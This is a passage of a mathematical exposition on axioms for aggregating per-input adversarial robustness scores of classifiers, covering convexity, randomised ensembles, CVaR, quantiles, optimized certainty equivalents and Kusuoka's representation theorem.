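Zhao and colleagues prove that fragility has five properties, taken from earlier work by Brown and Sim. Monotonicity, positive homogeneity and subadditivity are familiar. The other two concern the ends of the scale. *Pro-robustness* requires fragility to be 0 if the decision meets the target whatever happens. *Anti-fragility* requires it to be infinite if the decision misses the target even when the forecast is exactly right.

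These last two properties are incompatible with translation equivariance. If every cost falls by 10, the overruns are 10 and 20, and the fragility falls from 2 to 1. If every cost rises by 10, the grocer misses the target even with a perfect forecast, and the fragility becomes infinite. A constant overrun of c has a fragility of either 0 or infinity, depending on its sign, so fragility is not in the unit of the costs. It is measured in cost per unit of forecast error.

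Fragility isn't law-invariant either, since it depends on which forecast error leads to which cost. If an error of 10 led to a cost of 130 and an error of 20 to a cost of 120, the fragility would be 3 instead of 2, even if the two errors were equally likely. Of the five axioms for population-level measures, fragility satisfies monotonicity, normalisation and convexity. That is reasonable for a grocer, who has a fixed target and wants to know how much a bad forecast will cost. For an image classifier, the distance to the nearest adversarial example already relates failure to the size of the disturbance for each image. The population-level measure only has to combine those distances, and for that purpose a result in the same unit is more useful than a rate.

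## Why should averaging two models' scores never look worse than the models themselves?

Normalisation and translation equivariance determine Φ for a model with the same score on every input. They constrain Φ little when a model's scores differ between inputs, and convexity matters most there. If Φ is 3 for one model and 5 for another, it must be at least 4 for the profile that averages their scores on each input.

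*Cash Sub-additive Risk Measures and Interest Rate Ambiguity* (2007) justifies the axiom by the principle that diversification should not increase risk, which applies to investors but not to networks. Justifying the axiom for models requires either a system that has the averaged scores or a reason that doesn't depend on such a system.

### Choosing a model at random

One candidate is a classifier that tosses a weighted coin for every input and uses model 1 with probability t and model 2 otherwise. Fix an input, and let l₁(δ) and l₂(δ) be the two models' losses under a perturbation δ, for example 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Each model's score is one minus its worst loss:

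S₁ = 1 − max l₁(δ) and S₂ = 1 − max l₂(δ).

Suppose the attacker has to choose δ before the coin lands. This is the usual assumption, and *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) builds it into the definition of adversarial risk. The attacker then maximises the expected loss, so the randomised classifier scores

S = 1 − max [t l₁(δ) + (1 − t) l₂(δ)].

No single δ can do more damage than the worst perturbation for model 1 and the worst for model 2 would do separately. The maximum is therefore at most t max l₁(δ) + (1 − t) max l₂(δ), which gives

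S ≥ tS₁ + (1 − t)S₂

at every input. The step to the whole population takes two axioms:

Φ(S) ≥ Φ(tS₁ + (1 − t)S₂) ≥ tΦ(S₁) + (1 − t)Φ(S₂).

The first inequality is monotonicity and the second is concavity, which is the form the convexity axiom takes for Φ. A measure with both properties never gives the randomised classifier a lower score than the weighted average of its two members' scores.

For the mean, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) works out exactly when choosing between two models by a fair coin flip helps. It depends on the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool either model, but never both with the same perturbation. On those inputs, the attacker has to guess which model will answer. Suppose attacks succeed on 50% of inputs against one model and 45% against the other, and the share of such inputs is 10%. The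 coin flip lowers the success rate to (50 + 45 − 10)/2 = 42.5%, which is lower than for either model alone. If the share is only 3%, the rate is 46%, which is still below the two models' average of 47.5%, as the derivation guarantees, but above the second model's 45%.

They prove that the coin beats both models exactly when this share exceeds the gap between the two success rates, and that a fair coin is then the best one. An earlier defence claimed a 90/10 split as its unique optimum, which the theorem rules out. In practice the gain tends to be small, because a perturbation that fools one network often fools another. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, 2023) describe findings on the value of randomisation in general as conflicting. Heredia and Sammut (*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*,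 2025) conclude that it can play a crucial role when there are many classes.

An attacker who sees the coin before choosing δ can use the worst perturbation for whichever model came up, so the score is exactly tS₁ + (1 − t)S₂ and the argument still works. The argument fails if the attacker can resubmit the same photograph until the coin falls the right way, because an input then survives only if neither model has an adversarial example there. If one model fails only on the first of ten inputs and the other only on the second, the randomised classifier eventually fails on both, so its robust accuracy is 80%, against 90% for each model.

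### Votes and averaged networks

Most ensembles run every member and combine the answers instead of picking one member at random. Dbouk and Shanbhag put the extra computation for the best deterministic ensembles at four to five times. The derivation doesn't cover such ensembles, because their scores can fall below the average of their members' scores.

Majority voting can be much more robust than selecting a model at random, or much less, depending on how the models' failures overlap. Suppose three models vote on three inputs with two possible labels. On the first input, one perturbation fools models 1 and 2. On the second, one fools models 1 and 3, and on the third, one fools models 2 and 3. Each model withstands attack on only one input, for a robust accuracy of 33%, while the vote fails on all three, for a robust accuracy of 0%. If each model had instead failed on a different single input,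 the vote would have withstood attack on all three.

Averaging the networks' outputs and measuring the distance to the nearest adversarial example fails for another reason. Suppose that near one photograph, the first network's margin for the correct label starts at 10 and falls by 10 per unit of perturbation, so its distance is 1. The second network's margin starts at 9 and falls by 1 per unit, so its distance is 9. The averaged margin starts at 9.5 and falls by 5.5 per unit, so it reaches zero at about 1.7. This is less than the average distance of 5 because the first network contributes most of the averaged slope. If the networks swap roles on a second photograph, each has a mean distance of 5 over the two photographs, while the averaged network has a mean of about 1.7.

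None of this violates the axiom, which concerns the averaged profile, not a voting or averaged network. But it means nobody can defend convexity by saying that ensembles are good.

### How the quantile fails

Suppose models E and F are scored on ten equally weighted inputs. E scores 0 on the first input and 10 on the rest, while F scores 0 on the second input and 10 on the rest. The 15% quantile is the second-lowest score, which is 10 for both models. Averaging their scores input by input gives 5 on the first two inputs and 10 on the other eight, so the 15% quantile of the averaged scores is 5.

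CVaR at the same level rises instead, from about 3.33 for each model to 5 for the averaged profile. Each model's worst 15% consists of the input that scores 0 and half of one that scores 10, so its CVaR is (0 + ½·10)/1.5, or about 3.33.

| Weight on model E | 15% quantile | CVaR at 15% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.33 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.17 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 4.17 | 9 |
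| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 9 |

The quantile does not depend on how bad the worst 10% of inputs are. Each model has one failure, which falls within that 10%. Averaging makes the failure half as severe but spreads it over 20% of the inputs, so it affects the quantile.

If the scores are survival probabilities multiplied by 10, the averaged profile belongs to a classifier that tosses a fair coin between E and F. This classifier is sure to survive on eight inputs, whereas E alone is sure to survive on nine. A buyer who regards a 50% chance of survival on a photograph as no better than certain failure could reasonably accept the quantile's ranking, but most buyers would care that E is certain to fail on its bad input.

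### Averaging scores and pooling populations

A second way to mix E and F, easily confused with the first, is to pool their scores into one set of twenty, two of them 0 and eighteen 10. This *pooled* distribution is the same as each model's own, so every law-invariant measure assigns it the same value as E or F. The CVaR stays at 3.33, whereas averaging the scores input by input raised it to 5.

*An axiomatic foundation for optimized certainty equivalents* (Blier-Wong, Lauzier and Van Oosten, 2026) calls the two operations outcome mixtures and probabilistic mixtures. An outcome mixture combines two losses in every state of the world, while a probabilistic mixture selects one of them at random. The convexity axiom applies only to outcome mixtures.

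The randomised classifier produces an averaged profile if the laboratory records each photograph's expected survival before tossing the coin, and a pooled profile if it tosses first and then records whether the chosen model survived. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, prove that under a convex, law-invariant risk measure the pool is never less risky than the average. Part of the improvement in CVaR from randomisation therefore comes from scoring before the toss, and a laboratory that reports such a figure ought to say so. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) similarly distinguishes two ways of hedging against unknown probabilities. Randomisation replaces them with chance, while diversification secures part of the payoff itself.

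Merging test sets is also a form of pooling. Suppose a model scores 1 on every daytime photograph, and at night it scores 0 on a quarter of photographs and 2 on the rest. Its CVaR at the 50% level is 1 by day and 1 by night. If the two sets are the same size, the worst half of the merged set contains all the zeros, which make up 12.5% of the total, and the rest of that half is ones. The CVaR is therefore 0.75. These numbers adapt an example by Delage and colleagues. The worst inputs in a merged set can come from either set in any proportion, so the CVaR of a pool is never higher than the weighted average of the separate CVaRs. Averaging published CVaRs for day and night therefore gives a figure that is either correct or too optimistic.

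Frittelli, Maggis and Peri (2018), in *Risk Measures on P(R) and Value At Risk with Probability/Loss function*, study risk measures as functions of distributions, where pooling is the natural way to mix. Some familiar properties change when scores are pooled rather than averaged. For example, averaging two models' scores can push the quantile below that of both models, but pooling them can't. If at most 5% of photographs score below 3 by day, and at most 5% do at night, then at most 5% do in the merged set.

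| Measure | Average of two profiles, input by input | Pool of two distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Equal to the average of the two numbers | Equal to the average of the two numbers |
| Worst case | At least the average | The lower of the two numbers |
| Quantile | Can be lower than both | Between the two numbers |
| CVaR | At least the average | At most the average |

Extending the axiom's guarantee from averaging to pooling would mean that a pool always gets at least the average of the two numbers. Frittelli and colleagues prove that this conflicts with translation equivariance if the measure has to cover every distribution and meet a continuity condition. If a tiny share ε of inputs had an enormous score κ, a measure with this guarantee would have to add at least εκ for them, so a few inputs with very high scores could raise it without limit. The mean has this weakness and therefore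 fails the continuity condition.

A measure can satisfy all five axioms and still score a pool of two populations higher than either one. *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes through a Distributional Lens* (2022) gives an example that, in terms of scores, is the lower of two quantities: the CVaR at 50%, and 0.8 times the mean plus 0.2 times the CVaR at 10%. A population with scores of 5 on 90% of inputs and 0 on the rest gets 3.6, as does one with scores of 5 on half its inputs and 3.6 on the other half. An equal pool of the two gets 3.8. A vendor whose model gets 3.6 by day and 3.6 by night could therefore report 3.8 overall, which seems hard to defend. Delage and colleagues prove that subtracting a multiple of the semideviation from the mean can reward pooling in the same way, although that measure also meets the axioms when the multiple is at most 1.

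### Quasi-convexity

Read literally, "never look worse than the models themselves" asks for less than convexity does. It requires only that

Φ(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂) ≥ min(Φ(R₁), Φ(R₂)).

For a risk measure, the corresponding condition is *quasi-convexity*, which replaces the minimum with a maximum and reverses the inequality. *Intrinsic risk measures* (2016) derives it from the diversification principle that if two positions are each no riskier than a third, no blend of them is riskier than the third.

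The two conditions coincide for any translation equivariant measure. Suppose Φ(R₁) = a and Φ(R₂) = b, with a below b. Adding b − a to all of the first model's scores raises its number to b, so both profiles now get b. By quasi-convexity, their weighted average gets at least b. That average contains an extra λ(b − a) on every input, which translation equivariance lets us take off again:

Φ(λR₁ + (1 − λ)R₂) ≥ b − λ(b − a) = λa + (1 − λ)b.

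This is the full convexity axiom. The quantile is translation equivariant, so it must fail both conditions. It does so for E and F, which each score 10 while their average scores 5.

Without translation equivariance, a measure can satisfy quasi-convexity but not convexity. For example, the square of the mean survival probability is 0.36 for a model with a mean of 0.6 and 0.64 for one with a mean of 0.8. Their averaged profile has a mean of 0.7 and scores 0.49. This is above 0.36, so quasi-convexity holds, but below the average score of 0.50, so convexity fails. *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice* (2015) describes quasi-convexity as a way to separate the idea of diversification from the assumption that cash is always available, and *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (2026) notes that convexity and cash-additivity are too restrictive for many applications.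 Survival probabilities are one such case because there is little reason to require translation equivariance for them, so quasi-convexity is the better axiom for someone who wants only the diversification principle.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

The measures that Blier-Wong and colleagues characterise are convex under averaging and never reward pooling. For scores, an *optimized certainty equivalent* has the form

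Φ(R) = max over r of { r − E[ℓ(r − R)] }.

The formula gives a model credit for a reference level r and then charges a penalty ℓ that depends on how far each input falls short of r. The level r is whichever one gives the best total. The penalty must be a convex function with ℓ(0) = 0 and ℓ(x) ≥ x. Different penalties produce several measures that have already come up:

- ℓ(x) = x gives the mean.
- ℓ(x) = max(x, 0)/α gives CVaR at level α.
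- ℓ(x) = (exp(γx) − 1)/γ gives the entropic measure.
- ℓ(x) = x + κx² gives the mean minus κ times the variance. This penalty also grows when a score is far above r, which is why the measure breaks monotonicity.

Blier-Wong and colleagues prove that three axioms characterise this family. Their version of *normalisation* requires that a constant c be assigned the value c. *Strong risk aversion* means that spreading the scores further apart without changing their mean never raises the number. The third axiom, *fair-coin compensation*, is new. Suppose two banks must take on two losses, and a fair coin decides who gets which. Before the toss, they may agree on a payment from whoever gets the milder loss to whoever gets the harsher one. The axiom requires that some payment bring each bank's risk down to the average of the two losses' separate risks, or as close to it as they like, and that no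 payment bring it lower.

The day and night photographs show how this works for CVaR. Pooling them lowered the CVaR at the 50% level from 1 to 0.75. If we first raise every daytime score by 0.5 and lower every night-time score by 0.5, the pool has scores of −0.5 on 12.5% of photographs and 1.5 on the rest, and its CVaR is 1 again. The shift lines up the medians of the two groups, so the worst half of the pool is made up of the worst half of each group.

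Value at risk fails fair-coin compensation at every level, which Blier-Wong and colleagues give as another reason for regulators to prefer expected shortfall. That argument is weak for robustness, because banks can pay each other, but half a unit of distance can't be transferred from daytime photographs to night-time ones. The axiom is also strict enough to exclude the average of two CVaRs at different levels, which satisfies all five population-level axioms and never rewards pooling. The average fails because the two CVaRs need different payments.

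The results are still useful to someone who accepts the family for other reasons. If an optimized certainty equivalent is monotone and positively homogeneous, it must be a weighted average of the mean and a single CVaR, with the worst case as the extreme form of CVaR. The user then chooses only the size of the tail and the weight on it. Positive homogeneity is easy to justify for distances because their unit is arbitrary.

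### Models are not portfolios

Delage and colleagues prove that if every blend of the available options is also available, and the risk measure is convex and law-invariant, then choosing at random never beats the best fixed choice. A buyer of networks cannot choose a blend of them. Random selection is the nearest substitute, but few deployed classifiers use it, so most buyers need a different reason to accept convexity.

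Law invariance gives a better argument, which needs only one model. Models E and F have the same scores in a different order, so F can be treated as a rearrangement of E's profile instead of a second network. Any law-invariant measure gives both profiles the same number, and convexity then implies that scores of 5 and 5 on the first two inputs are at least as good as 0 and 10. In general, moving robustness from a more robust input to a less robust one, without overshooting, never lowers the number. This is strong risk aversion again, here in the form of an aversion to concentrated failure. It makes the mean an upper bound on every measure that satisfies the five axioms.

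Whether that aversion is right depends on the threat. If realistic perturbations have size 3, two photographs at distance 5 are both safe, which is better than having one at 0 and one at 10. If they have size 8, neither photograph at 5 is safe, but the one at 10 is. Someone who knows that attacks will have size 8 should reject convexity for raw distances and count the photographs that remain safe. The axiom suits people who don't know the size of the threat, or who think each extra unit of distance is worth less than the last.

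Convexity also makes a measure more sensitive to bad data. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, show that an arbitrarily small share of extreme losses can move a law-invariant coherent risk measure by any amount, whereas value at risk barely changes as long as that share is smaller than its tail. Distances limit the effect because they can't go below 0. Suppose a model has a distance of 10 on every photograph, except that 1% are mislabelled and score 0. The 5% quantile stays at 10, but the CVaR at 5% drops to 8. Losing a fifth of the score to labelling mistakes is a real drawback, though Shapiro and Li acknowledge that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage, since the measure would also reflect genuine failures on 1% of the photographs.

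The other, practical reply to the objection is that convex problems are easier to solve. When Dbouk and Shanbhag choose the probabilities for a randomised classifier, they need to compare only each model alone and a fair coin toss between them if there are two models. With any number of models, a set of probabilities that small changes can't improve is the best overall. CVaR shares this property, because one can search for the probabilities and the reference level r together, and no peak in the combined problem is lower than another. The quantile doesn't guarantee this. In the table for models E and F, it has a separate peak at each end, and if the peaks had different heights, a search that only climbed could stop at the lower one.

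This advantage shrinks when one trains a network. A network's score on an image is not a concave function of its internal weights, so training can get stuck whichever Φ one uses. An optimized certainty equivalent still helps, because optimising r along with the weights turns the whole objective into an ordinary average over inputs. Standard training methods, which estimate averages from small batches of data, can then optimise it.

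## What follows when all five axioms hold at once?

Together, the five axioms keep a model's overall robustness between its worst individual score and its mean score:

worst case ≤ Φ(R) ≤ E[R].

The worst case and the mean both satisfy all five axioms, so the axioms alone can't give bounds narrower than these two. In the ten-input example, every measure that satisfies the axioms gives model A a value from 0 to 4.0 and model B a value from 3 to 3.5.

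### Proving the bounds

The lower bound follows from monotonicity and the earlier result that Φ(c) = c. A model whose worst score is m scores at least m everywhere, so Φ(R) ≥ Φ(m) = m.

For the upper bound, suppose a model scores 0, 2, 4 and 6 on four equally weighted photographs. Move every score one photograph to the right, with the last score going to the first photograph, and repeat.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 |
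|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Shifted once | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Shifted twice | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Shifted three times | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The top four rows contain the same scores in different orders, so law invariance gives them the same number, Φ(R). By the convexity axiom, the average of two of these rows gets at least Φ(R). So does the average of the other two, and so does the average of those two averages. This final average is 3 on every photograph, and its number is 3. Therefore Φ(R) ≤ 3. With N photographs, the average of the N shifts likewise equals the mean score on every photograph.

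The bounds offer a quick way to reject a measure. Models E and F each had a 15% quantile of 10, above their mean of 9, so the quantile can't satisfy all five axioms. However, a measure can stay within the bounds and still fail an axiom. The geometric mean, for example, always lies between the worst case and the mean, but it isn't translation equivariant.

### Unequal weights and infinite populations

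The shifting argument relies on equal weights, and without them the upper bound can fail. For example, a test set might contain two photographs with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Different score profiles then always have different distributions, so law invariance imposes no constraint. The rule "report the score of the first photograph" satisfies all five axioms, but it gives 5 to a model that scores 5 on the first photograph and 0 on the second, although the mean is 3. Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, construct similar measures for larger test sets with unequal weights.

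Such measures exist only because Φ covers a single peculiar test set. The usual remedy is to define Φ on a population without *atoms*, meaning that any group of inputs with positive probability contains a smaller group with positive probability. Li, Namkoong and Xia call this a mild assumption in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* because most applications depend only on the distribution of the losses and not on the underlying space. In the example, a laboratory can treat the first photograph as three copies and the second as two, each copy with probability 0.2. The scores become 5, 5, 5, 0 and 0, and the five shifts give an upper bound of 3. Reporting the score of the first copy now violates law invariance, since reordering the copies can change it from 5 to 0.

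For a continuous distribution of scores between m and M, we sort the scores, cut them into N equally likely slices, and raise every score to the highest in its slice. By monotonicity, Φ(R) is at most the value of Φ for the raised profile, and shifting the slices shows that this value is at most the raised profile's mean. Raising the scores adds at most (M − m)/N to the mean, which goes to zero as N grows. Φ(R) is therefore at most the mean of the original scores whenever scores are bounded, without a separate continuity assumption.

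If pixel values run from 0 to 255, L∞ distances to adversarial examples are at most 255, provided the network doesn't give every possible image the same label. Koch-Medina and Munari (2014), in *Law-invariant risk measures*, recall that cash-additive risk measures are automatically finite and continuous on bounded positions (here, scores) but need not be either on unbounded ones. For example, if losses L follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the average of e^L is infinite, so the entropic measure with γ = 1 gives a robustness of minus infinity.

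The upper bound can also hold without monotonicity. Liebrich (2026), in *A unifying perspective on the collapse to the mean for law-invariant functionals*, recalls that law invariance, quasi-convexity and a continuity condition imply that spreading scores further apart around the same mean never improves the result. The continuity condition rules out sudden drops in Φ when a sequence of profiles reaches its limit. The mean minus the standard deviation meets these requirements and never exceeds the mean, even though it isn't monotone.

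### Dropping one axiom at a time

None of the five axioms follows from the other four. Each measure in this table breaks one axiom and satisfies the rest.

| Axiom broken | Measure | What happens | Bound broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law invariance | 0.75R₁ + 0.25R₂, for two equally likely inputs | Scores of 4 and 0 give 3, but 0 and 4 give 1 | Upper, as 3 is above the mean of 2 |
| Monotonicity | Mean − standard deviation | Raising one score in ten from 0 to 1 changes the number from 0 to −0.2 | Lower, as −0.2 is below the worst score of 0 |
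| Normalisation | Mean + 1 | A score of 0 everywhere gives 1 | Upper, as 1 is above the mean of 0 |
| Convexity | 15% quantile | Models E and F get 10 each, but their averaged scores get 5 | Upper, as 10 is above the mean of 9 |
| Translation equivariance | Mean of distances capped at 5 | A distance of 4 everywhere gives 4, and 7 everywhere gives 5 | Lower, as 5 is below the worst score of 7 |

The other axioms also hold. A weighted mean is linear, so it satisfies the concavity condition with equality. Subtracting the standard deviation preserves concavity because the standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) lists monotonicity, translation equivariance, law invariance and positive homogeneity among the properties of value at risk, and positive homogeneity implies normalisation. Capping distances preserves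 concavity because a cap limits how much a high score can raise the measure but not how much a low score can lower it.

Someone who objects to one axiom can therefore drop it and keep the other four. A researcher who agrees with Bastani and colleagues that distances above some threshold don't matter might choose the capped mean. This measure never exceeds the ordinary mean, but above the cap its value is no longer the distance of an equally robust uniform model.

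### A worst case over reweighted test sets

Every measure that satisfies the five axioms on a test set of N equally weighted inputs has the form

Φ(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + penalty(Q) }.

Here Q reweights the test set by giving each input i a weight q_i that is zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1. E_Q[R] is the average score under those weights. The penalty is a number from 0 to infinity that doesn't depend on the model, and it makes implausible mixes of inputs count for less. The robustness measure is the worst value, over all possible mixes, of the average score plus the penalty.

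Each axiom accounts for one part of the formula:

- Translation equivariance holds because the weights add up to 1, so adding c to every score adds c to every average.
- Monotonicity holds because no weight is negative.
- Normalisation requires the smallest penalty to be 0, since a score of zero everywhere makes every average zero.
- Concavity holds because the minimum of linear functions is concave.
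- Law invariance requires the penalty to stay the same when two inputs swap weights.

*Law-invariant functionals on general spaces of random variables* (2018) proves that a convex measure with the continuity condition above is law-invariant exactly when its penalty is.

To see why every measure has this form, picture the graph of Φ. Because Φ is concave, its graph lies on or below a tangent plane at each profile. The axioms force the slopes of that plane to be non-negative and to add up to 1, so they form a reweighting Q, and the plane's height at the zero profile is the penalty. Föllmer and Knispel give a formula for the smallest penalty that works, which for scores is

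penalty(Q) = the largest possible value of Φ(R) − E_Q[R], over all score profiles R.

If Q keeps the original equal weights, E_Q[R] is the ordinary mean. By the upper bound, Φ(R) − E[R] is never positive, and it is 0 for a uniform model. The penalty for the original weighting is therefore always 0.

The entropic measure shows how the penalty works. Its penalty is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far Q is from equal weights, divided by γ:

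penalty(Q) = (1/γ) × Σ q_i log(N q_i).

Suppose a model scores 0 and 2 on two photographs, with γ = 1. Equal weights give an average of 1 and no penalty, for a total of 1. Putting all the weight on the first photograph gives an average of 0 and a penalty of log 2, for a total of about 0.69. The total is smallest with weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, which give an average of 0.24 and a penalty of 0.33. That total is 0.57, which matches −log((1 + e^(−2))/2).

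If Φ is also positively homogeneous, every penalty is either 0 or infinite, and the formula reduces to the worst average over a fixed set of reweightings, which is the coherent case from earlier. For CVaR at 20% on ten inputs, the set contains every Q that gives no input more than half the weight. Föllmer and Knispel point out that Huber proved the coherent formula in robust statistics before it appeared in the finance literature. His proof is for a finite set of scenarios, so it applies to a test set.

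They describe the reweighted distributions as stress tests, with the penalty determining how seriously to take each one. This describes the calculation well but can make the test sound broader than it is. Reweighting only changes how often existing photographs appear. If the test set contains no photographs of snow, neither does any Q, so even the worst case doesn't measure performance when driving in snow.

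Infinite populations require one more condition, the *Fatou property*. If bounded score profiles converge to a limit, Φ of the limit must be at least the limit superior of their Φ values. Without this property, the formula may need objects that aren't true probability distributions. Researchers assumed it separately until Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi (2006), in *Law Invariant Risk Measures Have the Fatou Property*, proved that law-invariant convex risk measures on bounded positions always have it.

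### Building every measure from CVaR

Under law invariance, swapping weights between inputs doesn't change the penalty, so the worst arrangement of any set of weights puts the largest weight on the lowest score, the next largest on the second lowest, and so on. Weights that decline this way always form a mixture of CVaRs.

The scores 0, 2, 4 and 6, with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, have a weighted average of 2.0. When this average is broken into CVaRs, each CVaR's share is a drop in weight multiplied by the number of inputs before the drop. Each of the four drops is 0.1, counting the final one to zero, so the shares are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

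| Tail | CVaR | Share | CVaR × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 25% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Worst 50% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Worst 75% | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All inputs | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 2.0 |

This is the idea behind a theorem that Kusuoka published in 2001. It states that, on a population without atoms, every law-invariant coherent measure has the form

Φ(R) = min over μ in M of ∫ CVaR_α(R) dμ(α).

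Here CVaR_α is the CVaR at level α, and CVaR_0 is the worst case. Each μ is a probability distribution over values of α, like the column of shares in the table, and the integral is the average of the CVaRs weighted by μ. M is a set of such distributions, and it determines the measure.

Frittelli and Rosazza Gianin (2005), in *Law invariant convex risk measures*, extended the theorem to measures that need not be positively homogeneous, and Jouini and colleagues did the same without assuming the Fatou property. The extended formula adds a penalty:

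Φ(R) = min over μ of { ∫ CVaR_α(R) dμ(α) + β(μ) },

where β(μ) is zero or more and its smallest value is 0. This covers every measure that satisfies the five axioms. Kusuoka (2007), in *A remark on law invariant convex risk measures*, later gave a simple proof.

In the two-photograph example, the entropic measure's weights of 0.88 and 0.12 are equivalent to giving the worst half a share of 0.76 and the mean a share of 0.24. Measuring the same distances in a unit ten times as large changes the scores to 0 and 0.2, and the worst half's share falls to 0.10. The same shift in weight caused the earlier reversal between models A and B.

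The mean minus the semideviation is another useful test of the theorem, since its definition doesn't mention CVaR. With weight c on the penalty, it equals

min over α of { (1 − cα) × mean + cα × CVaR_α }.

The minimum occurs when the tail contains exactly the inputs that score below the mean. For model A with c = 1, this tail is the worst 40% of inputs, which average 1.5, so the formula gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3. For model B, the tail is the worst 50%, and the formula gives 3.25. Both results match the earlier values.

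*Pollution permits, Strategic Trading and Dynamic Technology Adoption* (2011), an economics paper that uses these measures, describes CVaR as a basis for all the law-invariant coherent ones. The comparison is apt, except that a vector is one fixed combination of basis vectors, while a risk measure can use different combinations for different models because it takes a minimum.

Different sets M can define the same measure. For example, the lower of the mean and the CVaR at 20% is always the CVaR at 20%, because the mean is never lower. Pichler and Shapiro prove that each law-invariant coherent measure has a unique smallest closed set M. They also show that the theorem holds exactly on a finite test set with equal weights, but some different measures give the same value on a small test set. On four photographs, CVaR at 10% and CVaR at 25% both equal the lowest score.

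The representation also shows when the axioms are enough to rank two models. If one model's CVaR is at least as high as another's at every level α, then every average of its CVaRs is at least as high too, and so is its overall number under any measure that satisfies the five axioms. If the CVaRs rank the models differently at two levels, as they do for models A and B, the axioms don't determine a ranking, because each CVaR is itself a measure that satisfies them.

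This rule decides more cases than comparing sorted scores. Take one model with scores of 1, 3, 3 and 5 and another with 0, 2, 4 and 6. Comparing sorted scores doesn't rank them, because the first model is better on its two worst inputs and worse on its two best. But the first model's CVaRs at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% are 1, 2, 2.33 and 3, against 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the second. Its CVaRs are also higher at the levels in between, so all the measures rank the first model at least as high.

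### Choosing which subpopulations to protect

The theorem has a practical meaning because CVaR measures how the worst-served subgroups fare. Li and colleagues define a subpopulation of size α as any group that makes up at least a share α of the population. It may mix ages, races or weather conditions in any way, and nobody has to name it in advance. If the CVaR of the robustness scores is 3 at the 20% level, every group containing at least a fifth of the inputs has an average score of at least 3.

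Li and colleagues then let the user combine several subpopulation sizes. The user picks a distribution over sizes, such as half the weight on 5% and half on 100%, and averages the worst-case losses using those weights. If the user picks a set of distributions, the measure is the highest of the resulting averages. Li and colleagues prove that every measure of this kind is coherent and law-invariant. They also prove that, on a population without atoms, every law-invariant coherent measure meeting their continuity conditions is of this kind. They acknowledge that this is essentially Kusuoka's theorem. They add an interpretation in terms of groups, which makes the choice of the set of distributions something that a hospital or a regulator could discuss.

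Li and colleagues offer a practical way to choose the group size α. In their example, a model predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. If the model should perform well for patients aged 50 or over of every race, α should be 5%, because the smallest of those groups makes up about 5% of the data. The researchers acknowledge that the result can be needlessly pessimistic, because it also covers groups nobody would consider worth protecting.

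Some measures protect smaller groups than their parameter suggests. One example from the paper, converted to scores, is a stricter version of CVaR that squares the shortfalls:

Φ(R) = max over r of { r − (1/α) × √E[max(r − R, 0)²] }.

This measure equals the worst average over all reweightings in which the mean square of N q_i is at most 1/α². Spreading the weight evenly over a share s of the inputs gives a mean square of 1/s, so all the weight can go to any group with s at least α². At α = 50%, that means any group with at least a quarter of the inputs. For the scores 0, 2, 4 and 6, ordinary CVaR at 50% is 1, but this measure is 0, the score of the worst quarter. At α = 20%, the group can be as small as 4% of the inputs, and part of the weight can go to even smaller groups, so a buyer who saw only the 20% figure could easily misunderstand the guarantee.

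Li and colleagues also interpret the axioms in terms of prediction errors, and they take convexity to mean that a further error matters more when the model is already making large errors. This is true of errors concentrated on a few inputs, but not of errors that affect every input equally. Translation equivariance implies that raising every loss from 7 to 8 adds the same amount to the measure as raising every loss from 0 to 1.

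### Fixing the weights in advance

The mean minus the semideviation used the worst 40% of inputs for model A and the worst 50% for model B. Someone comparing models may prefer a rule that gives the same weights to the same ranks for every model. *Comonotonic additivity*, one of Majumdar and Pavone's six axioms, achieves this by requiring Φ(R₁ + R₂) = Φ(R₁) + Φ(R₂) whenever two score profiles are comonotone, meaning that they rise and fall together from input to input.

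*Maximum Spectral Measures of Risk with given Risk Factor Marginal Distributions* (2020) states the consequence: on a population without atoms, a law-invariant coherent measure with this property is a *spectral* measure. In Kusuoka's formula, M then contains a single distribution μ, so no minimum remains:

Φ(R) = ∫ s(u) q_u(R) du,

where q_u(R) is the quantile of the scores at level u, and the integral runs over u from 0 to 1. The weight function s is non-negative, has a total of 1 and never increases as u rises, so a worse-served input never counts for less than a better-served one. The measure may also put a separate share of the weight on the worst case. Kusuoka proved the theorem under the Fatou property, and Tasche showed that the assumption was unnecessary.

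CVaR at 20% is the spectral measure with a weight of 5 up to u = 0.2 and 0 above it. The quantile is also comonotonically additive, but it puts all its weight on one rank, so the weight rises from zero and then falls back, which violates convexity.

Tasche gives semideviation as an example of a measure that can be coherent and law-invariant without being comonotonically additive. The mean minus the semideviation, for example, isn't additive for two models that score 0, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 4, 4, 4 on the same four inputs. The models never rank two inputs in opposite orders, so their profiles are comonotone. Their values are 0.25 and 2.25, which add up to 2.5. The summed profile is 0, 4, 4, 8, with a mean of 4 and a semideviation of 1, so its value is 3 rather than 2.5.

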